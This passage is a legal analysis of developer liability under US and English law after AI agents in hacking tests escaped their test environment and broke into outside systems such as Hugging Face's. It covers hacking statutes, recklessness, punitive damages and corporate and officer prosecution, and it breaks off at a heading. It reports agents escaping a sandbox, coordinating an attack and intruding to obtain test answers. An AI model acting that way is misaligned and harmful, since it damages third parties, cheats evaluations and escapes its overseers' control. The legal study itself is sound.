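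Under the hacking laws, a victim can count staff time spent responding to an attack, a kind of cost that Intel could not use to prove trespass in *Hamidi*. The CFAA lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. It can also sue on other grounds, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety, without meeting that threshold. Losses include the reasonable cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, so 50 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit counted the hours that Facebook's employees had spent investigating and responding to unauthorised access. The CDAFA also covers the expense of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged a system, and it sets no minimum loss.

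However, Hugging Face would have to prove a guilty state of mind, because most of the relevant CFAA offences require intentional access and the CDAFA requires knowing access. OpenAI's researchers meant their agents to attack test targets, but there is no public evidence that they meant them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle as LASST, but because it owns the computers, it would not need the UCL and could ask for compensation.

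The CFAA also excludes civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. OpenAI could argue that a complaint about poorly trained agents or a badly built test environment is such a claim. Hugging Face would reply that it was suing over the intrusion, not the quality of a program. The exclusion makes it unlikely that a court would extend the law to a developer that was merely careless.

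### Investigations and Anthropic's warning to investors

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim. In August, California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September and sued less than seven weeks later. Boone reports that at least eight states have separate lawsuits against OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT.

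The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported in October that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against deceptive claims about safety and against unfair practices, which federal law defines as those likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A company attacked by an AI agent without warning could hardly have avoided the injury, but the FTC would have to connect that injury to consumers.

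Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders about the possible cost of AI accidents. The November coalition quotes a phrase from the company's amended securities filing of 10 November, "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". According to the coalition, Anthropic says the harm could be so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

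Companies have good reason to describe risks broadly in these filings, because investors can sue over dangers that a company concealed. So the warning is not an admission that Anthropic would be legally responsible for what its agents do, but it does show that the company has considered losses far beyond those of an ordinary break-in. The warning could also help a developer argue against a duty of care, since the availability of insurance is one of the *Rowland* factors. But even if nobody can insure against a catastrophe, a developer might still be able to insure against the cost of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

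## When does carelessness become recklessness?

LASST and California's Attorney General both accuse OpenAI of acting knowingly, which is worse than carelessness and harder to prove. Recklessness lies between the two. A reckless developer is aware of a serious risk to outsiders and runs its test anyway, though it isn't sure anyone will be harmed. These distinctions affect which crimes a prosecutor can charge and whether a civil court can punish the developer as well as order it to compensate the victim.

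### Awareness and justification

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross deviation from proper conduct for both negligence and recklessness. The main difference is that a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk," while a negligent person fails to notice it. An engineer who has no idea that agents can get out of a test is not reckless, even if the danger was obvious to everyone else.

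A person is reckless only if they know of the risk and the risk is unjustifiable. Jurors judge whether it was justifiable in light of the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. A developer that runs a dangerous test to learn whether a model is safe to release has a respectable purpose, but that doesn't justify leaving out a precaution, such as an alarm, that would not have affected the results.

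Knowledge of a result requires practical certainty. A director who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that agents will damage a stranger's computer may be reckless, but does not know that they will.

Civil courts often use a different definition of recklessness, from section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. The defendant must have known of the risk, or have known facts that would make it obvious to another person in the same situation. The precaution must also have been so small a burden, compared with the risk, that omitting it shows indifference. This test resembles Hand's formula, but the risk must exceed the burden by a much wider margin. If a break-in has an expected cost of $5 million, a developer that refuses to spend $4 million to prevent it is negligent, while refusing to spend $20,000 would look like indifference.

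Gross negligence is a civil concept that doesn't require awareness. In California it means a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. It mostly matters where a contract limits liability. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with disabilities drowned at a city's summer camp after her mother had signed away the right to sue. The California Supreme Court held that such agreements generally can't bar claims of gross negligence. A business customer that agreed not to sue a developer for carelessness could use this rule, but a stranger would rarely need it.

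### Wilful blindness

A developer can't avoid a finding of knowledge by making sure nobody learns the truth. The leading American decision on this tactic is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryers carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's design, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

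The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only that Pentalpha be deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk is less than a high probability, and because indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, partly because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not treat it as such.

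The Model Penal Code has a similar rule but does not require deliberate avoidance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Suppose a director thinks it 90 percent likely that an agent is inside a stranger's computer, and goes home without checking. The director could have knowledge under the Code but would probably not be wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*. Both rules concern existing facts, so they suit an attack in progress better than a possible future attack.

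A developer would resemble Pentalpha if it hid a recent escape from an outside safety reviewer it had hired, or switched off its logs because it expected them to show attacks. On the published facts, OpenAI's on-call staff did neither on 27 June. They traced the alert, and OpenAI's account does not suggest that they thought agents were probably attacking outsiders. LASST alleges wilful blindness, so it will need evidence that OpenAI believed such attacks were probably happening and avoided confirming them.

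### The English test

English courts also require actual awareness. The House of Lords restored this rule for criminal damage, including arson, in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. The fire spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Everyone accepted that the boys had not realised it might spread. A jury convicted them of arson anyway, because the judge had followed an older case and told jurors to consider what would have been obvious to a reasonable adult.

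The House of Lords allowed the boys' appeal. It held that people are reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them (Law Gazette, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*). Someone who honestly fails to see a danger may be stupid or unimaginative, but that does not justify convicting them of a serious crime.

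Unlike the Code, the English test doesn't require a substantial risk or a gross deviation from proper conduct. A director who saw a small chance of minor damage, and could have prevented it by unplugging a cable, is therefore more likely to be reckless in England than under the Code.

People can be aware of a risk even if they refuse to think about it. In *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006), a man who had been drinking and using cannabis ran across a road without looking and dented a car. Magistrates found that he knew the risks and had deliberately closed his mind to them. The High Court of Justice upheld his conviction, reasoning that nobody can close their mind to a risk without realising that it exists.

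His lawyer also argued that a person running across a road worries about being hurt, not about damaging cars. The judges replied that the risk of a collision included the risk of damage to the car. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against a director who knew that agents instructed to hack were loose on the internet but claims to have worried only that they would cheat on the test.

### One accident, five versions of what the director knew

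Suppose a developer runs a large hacking test in an environment that is supposed to be sealed. An agent escapes and wrecks a small clinic's servers. The director of testing could have added live monitoring cheaply but did not. The cases in the table differ only in what the director knew when the test began.

| What the director knew | Most likely state of mind | Where lawyers would disagree |
|---|---|---|
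| Nothing about agents attacking outsiders | Negligence at most | Whether a reasonable developer would have found out |
| General reports that AI agents can be dangerous | Negligence | Whether a general worry counts as awareness of this risk |
| The developer's own test, in which agents attacked computers outside their assigned task | Negligence or recklessness | Whether the risk seemed substantial behind a barrier that had never failed |
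| An agent's escape last month | Probably recklessness | Whether the director thought it could happen again |
| Last month's escape, followed by the director's written decision to carry on unchanged | Recklessness | Whether the director's reasons justified the risk |

In the two cases where the director had seen no evidence about the developer's own agents, a prosecutor would struggle to prove even criminal negligence. The clinic's civil claim is easier to prove because it requires only ordinary negligence, which may include failing to install cheap monitoring.

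The developer's own test is the hardest case. The director knows that the agents will attack things they should leave alone, but may sincerely believe that they can't escape the test. The prosecution would look for evidence that the director doubted the barrier, such as a request to have it checked. After one escape, the belief is much harder to defend, and the director's best remaining argument is that the escape had a particular cause that no longer existed.

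A written decision to carry on changes the evidence more than the law. Jurors can read what the director thought about the danger instead of having to infer that the director considered it, and this may help the defence. If the director wrote that the agent had escaped through a server the company had since scrapped, that is a reason for changing nothing else. If the director wrote that a repair would delay the product launch, that suggests the director understood the risk and put the schedule first. Even this would not prove knowledge, because the director could have thought another escape likely without thinking it practically certain.

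### Ten expected attacks

The more times a developer runs the same test, the closer an attack comes to being practically certain. Suppose a developer has measured that its system attacks an outsider in one run out of 100,000, and then runs the test a million times. It should expect ten attacks. The chance of no attacks is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about e^−10, so at least one attack is about 99.995 percent likely.

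Read literally, the Model Penal Code treats this developer as acting knowingly, because few predictions of harm are more certain. It doesn't matter that the developer can't name the victims. A person who plants a bomb on an aeroplane doesn't need to see the passenger list to know that people will die.

Tort law does not generally treat harm as intentional just because a company knows that its large-scale activities will injure someone. Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person intends harm if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to result. But the official comment limits this rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. A railway company can be sure that its trains will seriously injure people over the years, but under the comment it does not injure them intentionally. Without this limit,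 a company's accidents could become intentional wrongs merely because it had grown large enough to be sure that some would happen.

A large company may be more certain of causing harm than many people whom the law condemns for knowingly injuring someone, so it is hard to justify morally why the law treats the company more leniently. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons nevertheless defends the distinction. He thinks people are especially blameworthy when they knowingly concentrate a high risk on a particular person or small group. A company that spreads a tiny risk across a great many people may not even be negligent, since some of them will suffer harm however careful the company is.

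The two answers depend on whether the relevant conduct is a single run or the whole programme. The Restatement's view would probably prevail in a civil case, because the victims of an internet attack could be anywhere. The Code's text contains no such limit, so a prosecutor could argue for knowledge, but recklessness describes the developer's fault better. The developer chose to make a million runs, so the negligible risk of each one is no excuse. If each of the ten expected attacks would cost its victim $50,000, the expected harm is $500,000. Omitting a $5,000 alarm that would prevent most of that harm is very hard to justify. If the only effective precaution cost $10 million and the research was valuable, going ahead might not be reckless.

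The calculation also assumes that runs fail independently. OpenAI's agents cooperated, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If attacks came only in groups of 700, the same average rate would imply about a 1.4 percent chance of any attack in a million runs. A developer might be reckless to take that risk, but an attack would be far from practically certain.

Once staff learn that a particular agent is attacking a particular company, this uncertainty is gone, and if they let the run continue, they do so knowing about the attack.

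### When precautions fail

A failed precaution can still rebut a charge of recklessness, because people who believe they have dealt with a danger are not consciously disregarding it. The *Model Penal Code* makes a mistake of fact a defence if the mistake means the person lacked the required state of mind. An honest but careless mistake therefore defeats a charge of recklessness but can still support one of negligence. Anthropic could make this argument about its three intrusions because it believed the test machines were offline.

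The precaution has to address the danger the defendant knew about. Two 2015 California appeal decisions on gross negligence, both involving the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, illustrate this. In *Grebing*, part of an exercise machine failed and hit a customer. The gym employed a technician to inspect and maintain its equipment, and the court held that the gym had not been grossly negligent. In *Jimenez*, a customer fell backwards off a treadmill and hit her head on another machine. She had evidence that the gym had put that machine inside the clear space the treadmill's manufacturer recommended, a problem that regular maintenance would not have fixed. The court let her claim go to trial.

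OpenAI's best evidence against recklessness is that it fixed the known flaw before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July. If the people who approved the restart thought that flaw was the whole problem, they were careless at worst. The fix would help them much less if they knew that agents had been looking for other ways out since May. An alarm is similarly poor evidence of good faith if nobody watches it, particularly if managers knew this.

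### Punitive damages

The most important civil consequence of conscious risk-taking is punitive damages, because conscious disregard of others' safety can amount to malice under section 3294 of California's Civil Code. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that the claimant must show that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. The legislature later added that the conduct must be "despicable", and gross negligence does not meet these requirements.

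The closest precedent for a case that relies on a developer's own test results is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed the problem for a few dollars per car but chose to save the money. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld.

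*Grimshaw* poses a problem for companies that use Hand's formula, because the appeal court treated Ford's comparison of lives with profits as a reason to punish the company. A developer that records such a calculation should count outsiders' losses in full and act on the result.

Genuine scientific doubt can protect a defendant. In 2019, a California appeal court rejected punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson over talcum powder, partly because scientists disagreed about whether it caused ovarian cancer. A developer could similarly argue that scientists disagree about whether its models tend to attack third parties, at least until its own agents have attacked someone.

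To win punitive damages, the claimant must also connect the wrong to somebody senior. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial independent authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. A manager responsible for eight shops and at least 65 employees qualified. OpenAI's on-call staff probably would not qualify, but a research head who approved the restart might. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not know about the message board therefore helps it more against punitive damages than against an ordinary negligence claim.

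A court can award punitive damages only if the underlying claim succeeds. If the economic loss rule defeats a hacked company's negligence claim, the company needs another claim, such as one under the CDAFA, which allows punitive damages for wilful violations committed with malice, oppression or fraud.

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct. It added in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, though a higher ratio may be acceptable if a particularly egregious act caused only a small economic loss. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), jurors may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, so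 a jury hearing a claim by Hugging Face could not increase its award to punish OpenAI for the intrusion at Modal.

English courts award punitive damages far less often. A private victim can win them mainly when the defendant calculated that its conduct would earn more than it would have to pay in compensation. A merely reckless developer would usually pay compensation alone.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

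A California jury has already punished NSO Group, an Israeli company that develops and licenses the spyware Pegasus. WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, alleging that it had sent malware to about 1,400 phones and other devices to spy on their users. *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk, explains that Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under the CFAA before the trial on damages.

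In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 as compensation and added punitive damages of $167,254,000, about 376 times as much. The jury found that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud in violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*.

Hamilton reduced the punitive award to about $4 million in October 2025 by capping it at nine times the compensation. Scroll.in's *US court bans NSO Group from using spyware to target WhatsApp users* quotes her explanation that there had not yet been enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to conclude that NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious". An AI developer could make the same argument about attacks during testing, which are even newer.

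She also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp. CyberScoop reports that the ban does not cover NSO's customers or Meta's other products. NSO appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO was still filing arguments in the appeal in August 2026.

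NSO's position was much worse than that of a developer whose test goes wrong, because NSO chose to sell a product designed to break into phones. WhatsApp didn't have to prove that NSO had ignored warnings of an accident. A developer testing its agents also wants them to hack, but only against targets it has permission to use. A victim of such a test would have to show that someone senior at the developer knew the agents might attack outsiders and consciously disregarded the danger.

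Hamilton's cap would also keep the punishment small if the victim's losses were small. If a hacked company proved $500,000 in response costs, the punishment could not exceed nine times that amount, or $4.5 million, however wealthy the developer was.

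## Can a company or its officers be prosecuted?

American prosecutors can charge both a company and the people who work for it. After a test-time attack, the obvious charge is hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but prosecutors would have to prove that somebody meant to enter a computer without permission. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic has published suggests that anyone did. If an attack killed someone, manslaughter would be a more promising charge, because it can rest on the developer's own carelessness.

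### The federal hacking law, element by element

Four of the CFAA's offences could plausibly cover an attack on an outsider's computer.

| Offence | What the defendant must have meant to do | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Access a computer without authorisation | None, because the offence does not require damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A): sending harmful code or commands | Cause damage | Intent |
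| Section 1030(a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Access a computer without authorisation | None |

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying files may not count as damage, so the offence of obtaining information best fits much of the Hugging Face attack.

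The CFAA doesn't define access. It applies to a "person", which includes a company but not a piece of software, so a prosecutor would have to argue that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers by means of its agents. A court might well accept that argument. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, describes a civil case in which Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI browser kept entering customers' password-protected accounts after Amazon had forbidden it. The judge applied existing hacking law and granted a preliminary injunction, although by late July it was on hold pending an appeal. However, Perplexity's users had sent the browser to Amazon, so the visits were clearly intentional.

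Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. Hugging Face had not agreed to the intrusion, and being a customer gave OpenAI no right to use other people's logins. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic could answer that it thought its models were attacking a simulation.

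Most prosecutions would fail for lack of intent. In 1986 Congress raised the mental requirement for unauthorized access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions rather than "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". Leaving a test environment badly sealed is careless, but OpenAI's researchers meant their agents to attack test targets, not Hugging Face.

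The recklessness offence does not solve this problem, because recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A man who deliberately logs into a hospital's system without permission to look around, knowing that he might delete something, commits the offence if he then deletes something. An engineer who runs a test knowing that an agent might escape is also taking a risk, but has not intentionally accessed the hospital's computer.

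Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, nevertheless think the offence could expose a developer to prosecution. They are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that defends companies in such cases. They think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by running a model built to exploit software, with its safeguards off and a restricted internet connection. That is a reasonable account of recklessness about damage, but the provision they quote also requires intentional access, and their account leaves open who intended it.

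A prosecutor who could prove intentional access would not need to prove recklessness, since section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers damage that the defendant had no reason to expect. Proving recklessness would mainly allow a longer sentence. A first offence of reckless damage carries up to five years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such as a loss of $5,000, while a first offence under section 1030(a)(5)(C) carries at most one year.

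### United States v. Morris

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris. In October 1988 Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a program that would copy itself from one computer to another. According to the appeal court, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate. He did not want to damage anything, and he designed the program to use little of each computer's time so that it would not interfere with normal work.

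Morris also tried to keep the program from flooding any one computer by having it check for an existing copy before copying itself. He realised that programmers could block it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would make this check.

On 2 November Morris released the program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from him at Cornell. By about 11:28 that evening, thousands of American computer systems had stopped working, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Universities,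 military sites and medical research centres each spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the program.

A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the CFAA. ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face AI breach is most consequential hack* notes that this was the first felony conviction under the 1986 Act. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

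On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to stop people using their computers and cause a loss. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York and neighbouring states, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes such harm. The judges held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. An older version had repeated the mental requirement before the part about harm, and the judges inferred that Congress had dropped the repetition on purpose.

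Morris also argued that he had permission to use some computers on the network and had merely exceeded it. The court answered that he had used ordinary network services in ways unrelated to their purpose and had designed the program to enter machines where he had no account.

Morris's case resembles that of an escaped agent in several ways. He was convicted even though he was running an experiment, did not want the damage, had tried to limit it, and gave the program no directions after releasing it. Similarly, a developer that had intentionally accessed an outsider's computer could not defend itself by showing that its agents did more harm than it expected.

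The comparison with Morris fails because he intended the access. He designed his program to enter other people's computers without permission and released it on a public network, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. A closer parallel would be Morris testing the program on three machines in a locked room, wrongly believing that they had no connection to the network. The court's decision would not have supported convicting him then, because he would not have meant to enter anyone else's computer.

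In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier misses this difference. He asks why the government isn't charging OpenAI under the CFAA and how the attack differs from the Morris case, which he calls "also an experiment that escaped the lab". But Morris released his program himself. Schneier is more persuasive when he says he thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. However, that is an argument about how governments would react, and it doesn't make the offence easier to prove.

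Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a vehicle. Like Morris, Porsche had intended to access the machine it damaged.

### Ways round the intent requirement

A prosecutor could treat the agent as the company's instrument. This works well when someone directs the misuse. As Alston & Bird explain, a user who tells an agent to break into a company is using the agent as a tool, so the user's own intent is enough. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

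But using an instrument doesn't give its owner an intent he lacks. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. If he was shooting at a paper target, he had no guilty intent to transfer, though he might be guilty of manslaughter. OpenAI's researchers were like the man shooting at the paper target, because they had permission to attack the systems they had set up for the test.

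A prosecutor could also ask jurors to infer intent from the test itself, since jurors usually infer intent from conduct. They would hear that OpenAI told its agents to hack, ran them without filters and restarted them after an earlier escape. Each fact makes an attack more predictable, which helps to prove recklessness. To show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, the prosecutor would want more evidence, such as a message showing that a researcher expected the agents to break into Hugging Face for answers and was content to let them.

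Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first developer to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. After several incidents, he would call the next incident knowing. He is right that ignorance has become a poor excuse. But knowing that an agent can attack an outsider is different from being practically certain that it will, and the CFAA requires intent. Even a developer that ran enough tests to be sure some intrusions would happen could argue that being sure of this, without knowing who the victims would be, doesn't amount to intent.

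The case for prosecution would be much stronger if staff discovered an attack and let it continue, because they would be choosing to keep the company's agents inside a stranger's computer. The defence that they merely failed to act seems weak, since the company would still be running the agents on its own machines. OpenAI reported no such decision in its account of what happened in July.

Alston & Bird consider it hard to prove intent when an agent does something that nobody anticipated, but add that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis. They also mention wilful blindness, which can count as knowledge.

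California's hacking law is slightly easier to apply because it criminalizes knowingly *causing* a computer to be accessed without permission. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the company, rather than the agent, did the accessing, but would still have to prove knowledge.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge over these attacks under current law. He helped write the department's policy against prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith, so he may be more cautious than some prosecutors. His conclusion is still the most convincing on the published facts.

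### How a company commits a crime

A company has no mind of its own, so American federal law treats its employees' knowledge and intent as the company's. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had given illegal discounts to sugar shippers. Under the rule that developed from the case, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

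A company may be convicted of an employee's crime even if it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a local association that promoted the city to visitors. The threat broke competition law. It also violated company policy and the hotel manager's instructions, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction.

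Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack, the result would "read like a criminal indictment". He is right, because employees who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test would have intended the access, and their intent would count as OpenAI's. The real case is so difficult because the prosecution lacks the human intent that this substitution adds. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit criminal law in some cases.

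A court could try to close the gap by treating the AI agent as an employee. But the American Law Institute's summary of agency law classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be a legal agent. Applying the *Hilton* rule to software could also make a developer guilty of hacking even though it had told the agent to stay inside the test and had taken every sensible precaution. That would impose criminal liability without any human fault, which is a harsher rule than negligence law applies to claims for compensation.

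A company's guilt depends on finding a guilty employee. Prosecutors could try to combine what several employees knew, but courts have been reluctant to infer intent this way.

### The executive order, the bill and the absence of charges

President Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under the CFAA or any other applicable federal criminal law. That includes people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime.

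A president can order prosecutors to pursue certain cases first, but can't remove an element of an offence that Congress wrote. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order mostly describes directed misuse, in which people use AI to commit crimes. It might still lead prosecutors to look more closely at a developer they would otherwise have left alone.

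Changing the offence would take an act of Congress. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), but a day later LaCasse described it as still planned (*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

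A US senator's bill on liability for AI agents has separate rules for developers and for operators, who run the agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill most fully. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Prosecutors and plaintiffs would not have to prove that the developer intended an intrusion. The knowledge requirement would rarely protect a developer of advanced models, because hacking tests measure this ability. Most trials would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which jurors also decide in negligence claims.

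The rule for operators is less clear. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes such harm. The user who wanted a gym class would not be liable under 葉's version unless he expected his agent to do damage, but under Mills's he might only have to know that he was running an agent. It would also be odd to ask whether software was reckless, since recklessness means being aware of a risk. Congress would do better to apply the word to the operator.

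Making carelessness a federal crime would be unusual, though environmental law has precedents. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a worker accidentally broke an oil pipeline with a digging machine near an Alaskan river. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of the project's manager, Edward Hanousek, under a law against negligently polluting water, and held that ordinary negligence was enough. Hanousek received six months in prison, although he was off duty at home at the time of the accident.

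Supporters of the bill want that kind of pressure on executives. According to 葉, Murphy said that senior executives should be punished, and might even go to prison, if their products caused damage. Hawley argues that makers of agents should answer for reckless design, like makers of any other product. An opponent could reply that developers would risk prison for misjudging precautions that the industry is still working out. Bailey told Johnson that even an amendment might not help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

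Congress could not use the bill to punish the attacks of July 2026, because the Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct. 葉 adds that state attorneys general would be able to prosecute, a striking change because federal prosecutors normally bring federal criminal charges.

As far as is publicly known, no one has been charged over the attacks. At the end of July, Alston & Bird knew of no criminal case under the CFAA over autonomous hacking by an AI agent, and Mills wrote on 13 October that nobody had charged OpenAI. Hugging Face contacted the FBI in July, but federal prosecutors do not appear to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

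Hawley opened his own investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports. As a senator, he can't bring charges, but he can expose evidence that prosecutors might use.

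### When an officer is responsible

An executive who orders a break-in, or knowingly helps with one, is guilty of hacking like anybody else. One who simply ran the company while its agents attacked somebody is harder to prosecute, though in a few areas of law that role can be enough for a conviction.

The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him about unsanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park about them. They returned in March 1972 and found more signs of rodents. Park said he had consulted his staff, who told him the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. He said he could not have done anything more constructive.

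The jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, it was enough that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. The prosecution did not have to prove that he meant to break the law. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but not by saying that he had relied on subordinates who had already failed him.

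The penalty can include prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers but had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

The *Park* doctrine allows an officer to be convicted without proof of a guilty mind only where the underlying offence doesn't require one. The food and drug law punishes certain violations without proof of intent because food can injure people who have no means of checking it. The CFAA requires intentional access, so prosecutors couldn't rely on rank alone to convict a research director who hears that agents have escaped, asks a manager to fix the environment and then restarts the tests, even though the director's position seems similar to Park's. Congress could write a safety law for AI with similar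 strict duties, which would make *Park* highly relevant.

Section 387 of California's Penal Code requires a company or manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice to tell the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees, usually within 15 days. Failing to do so is a crime. The danger must carry a substantial probability of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure, and fall under some agency's regulatory authority. An ordinary computer break-in would not qualify, but an AI agent known to interfere with industrial machinery might.

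### If an attack killed somebody

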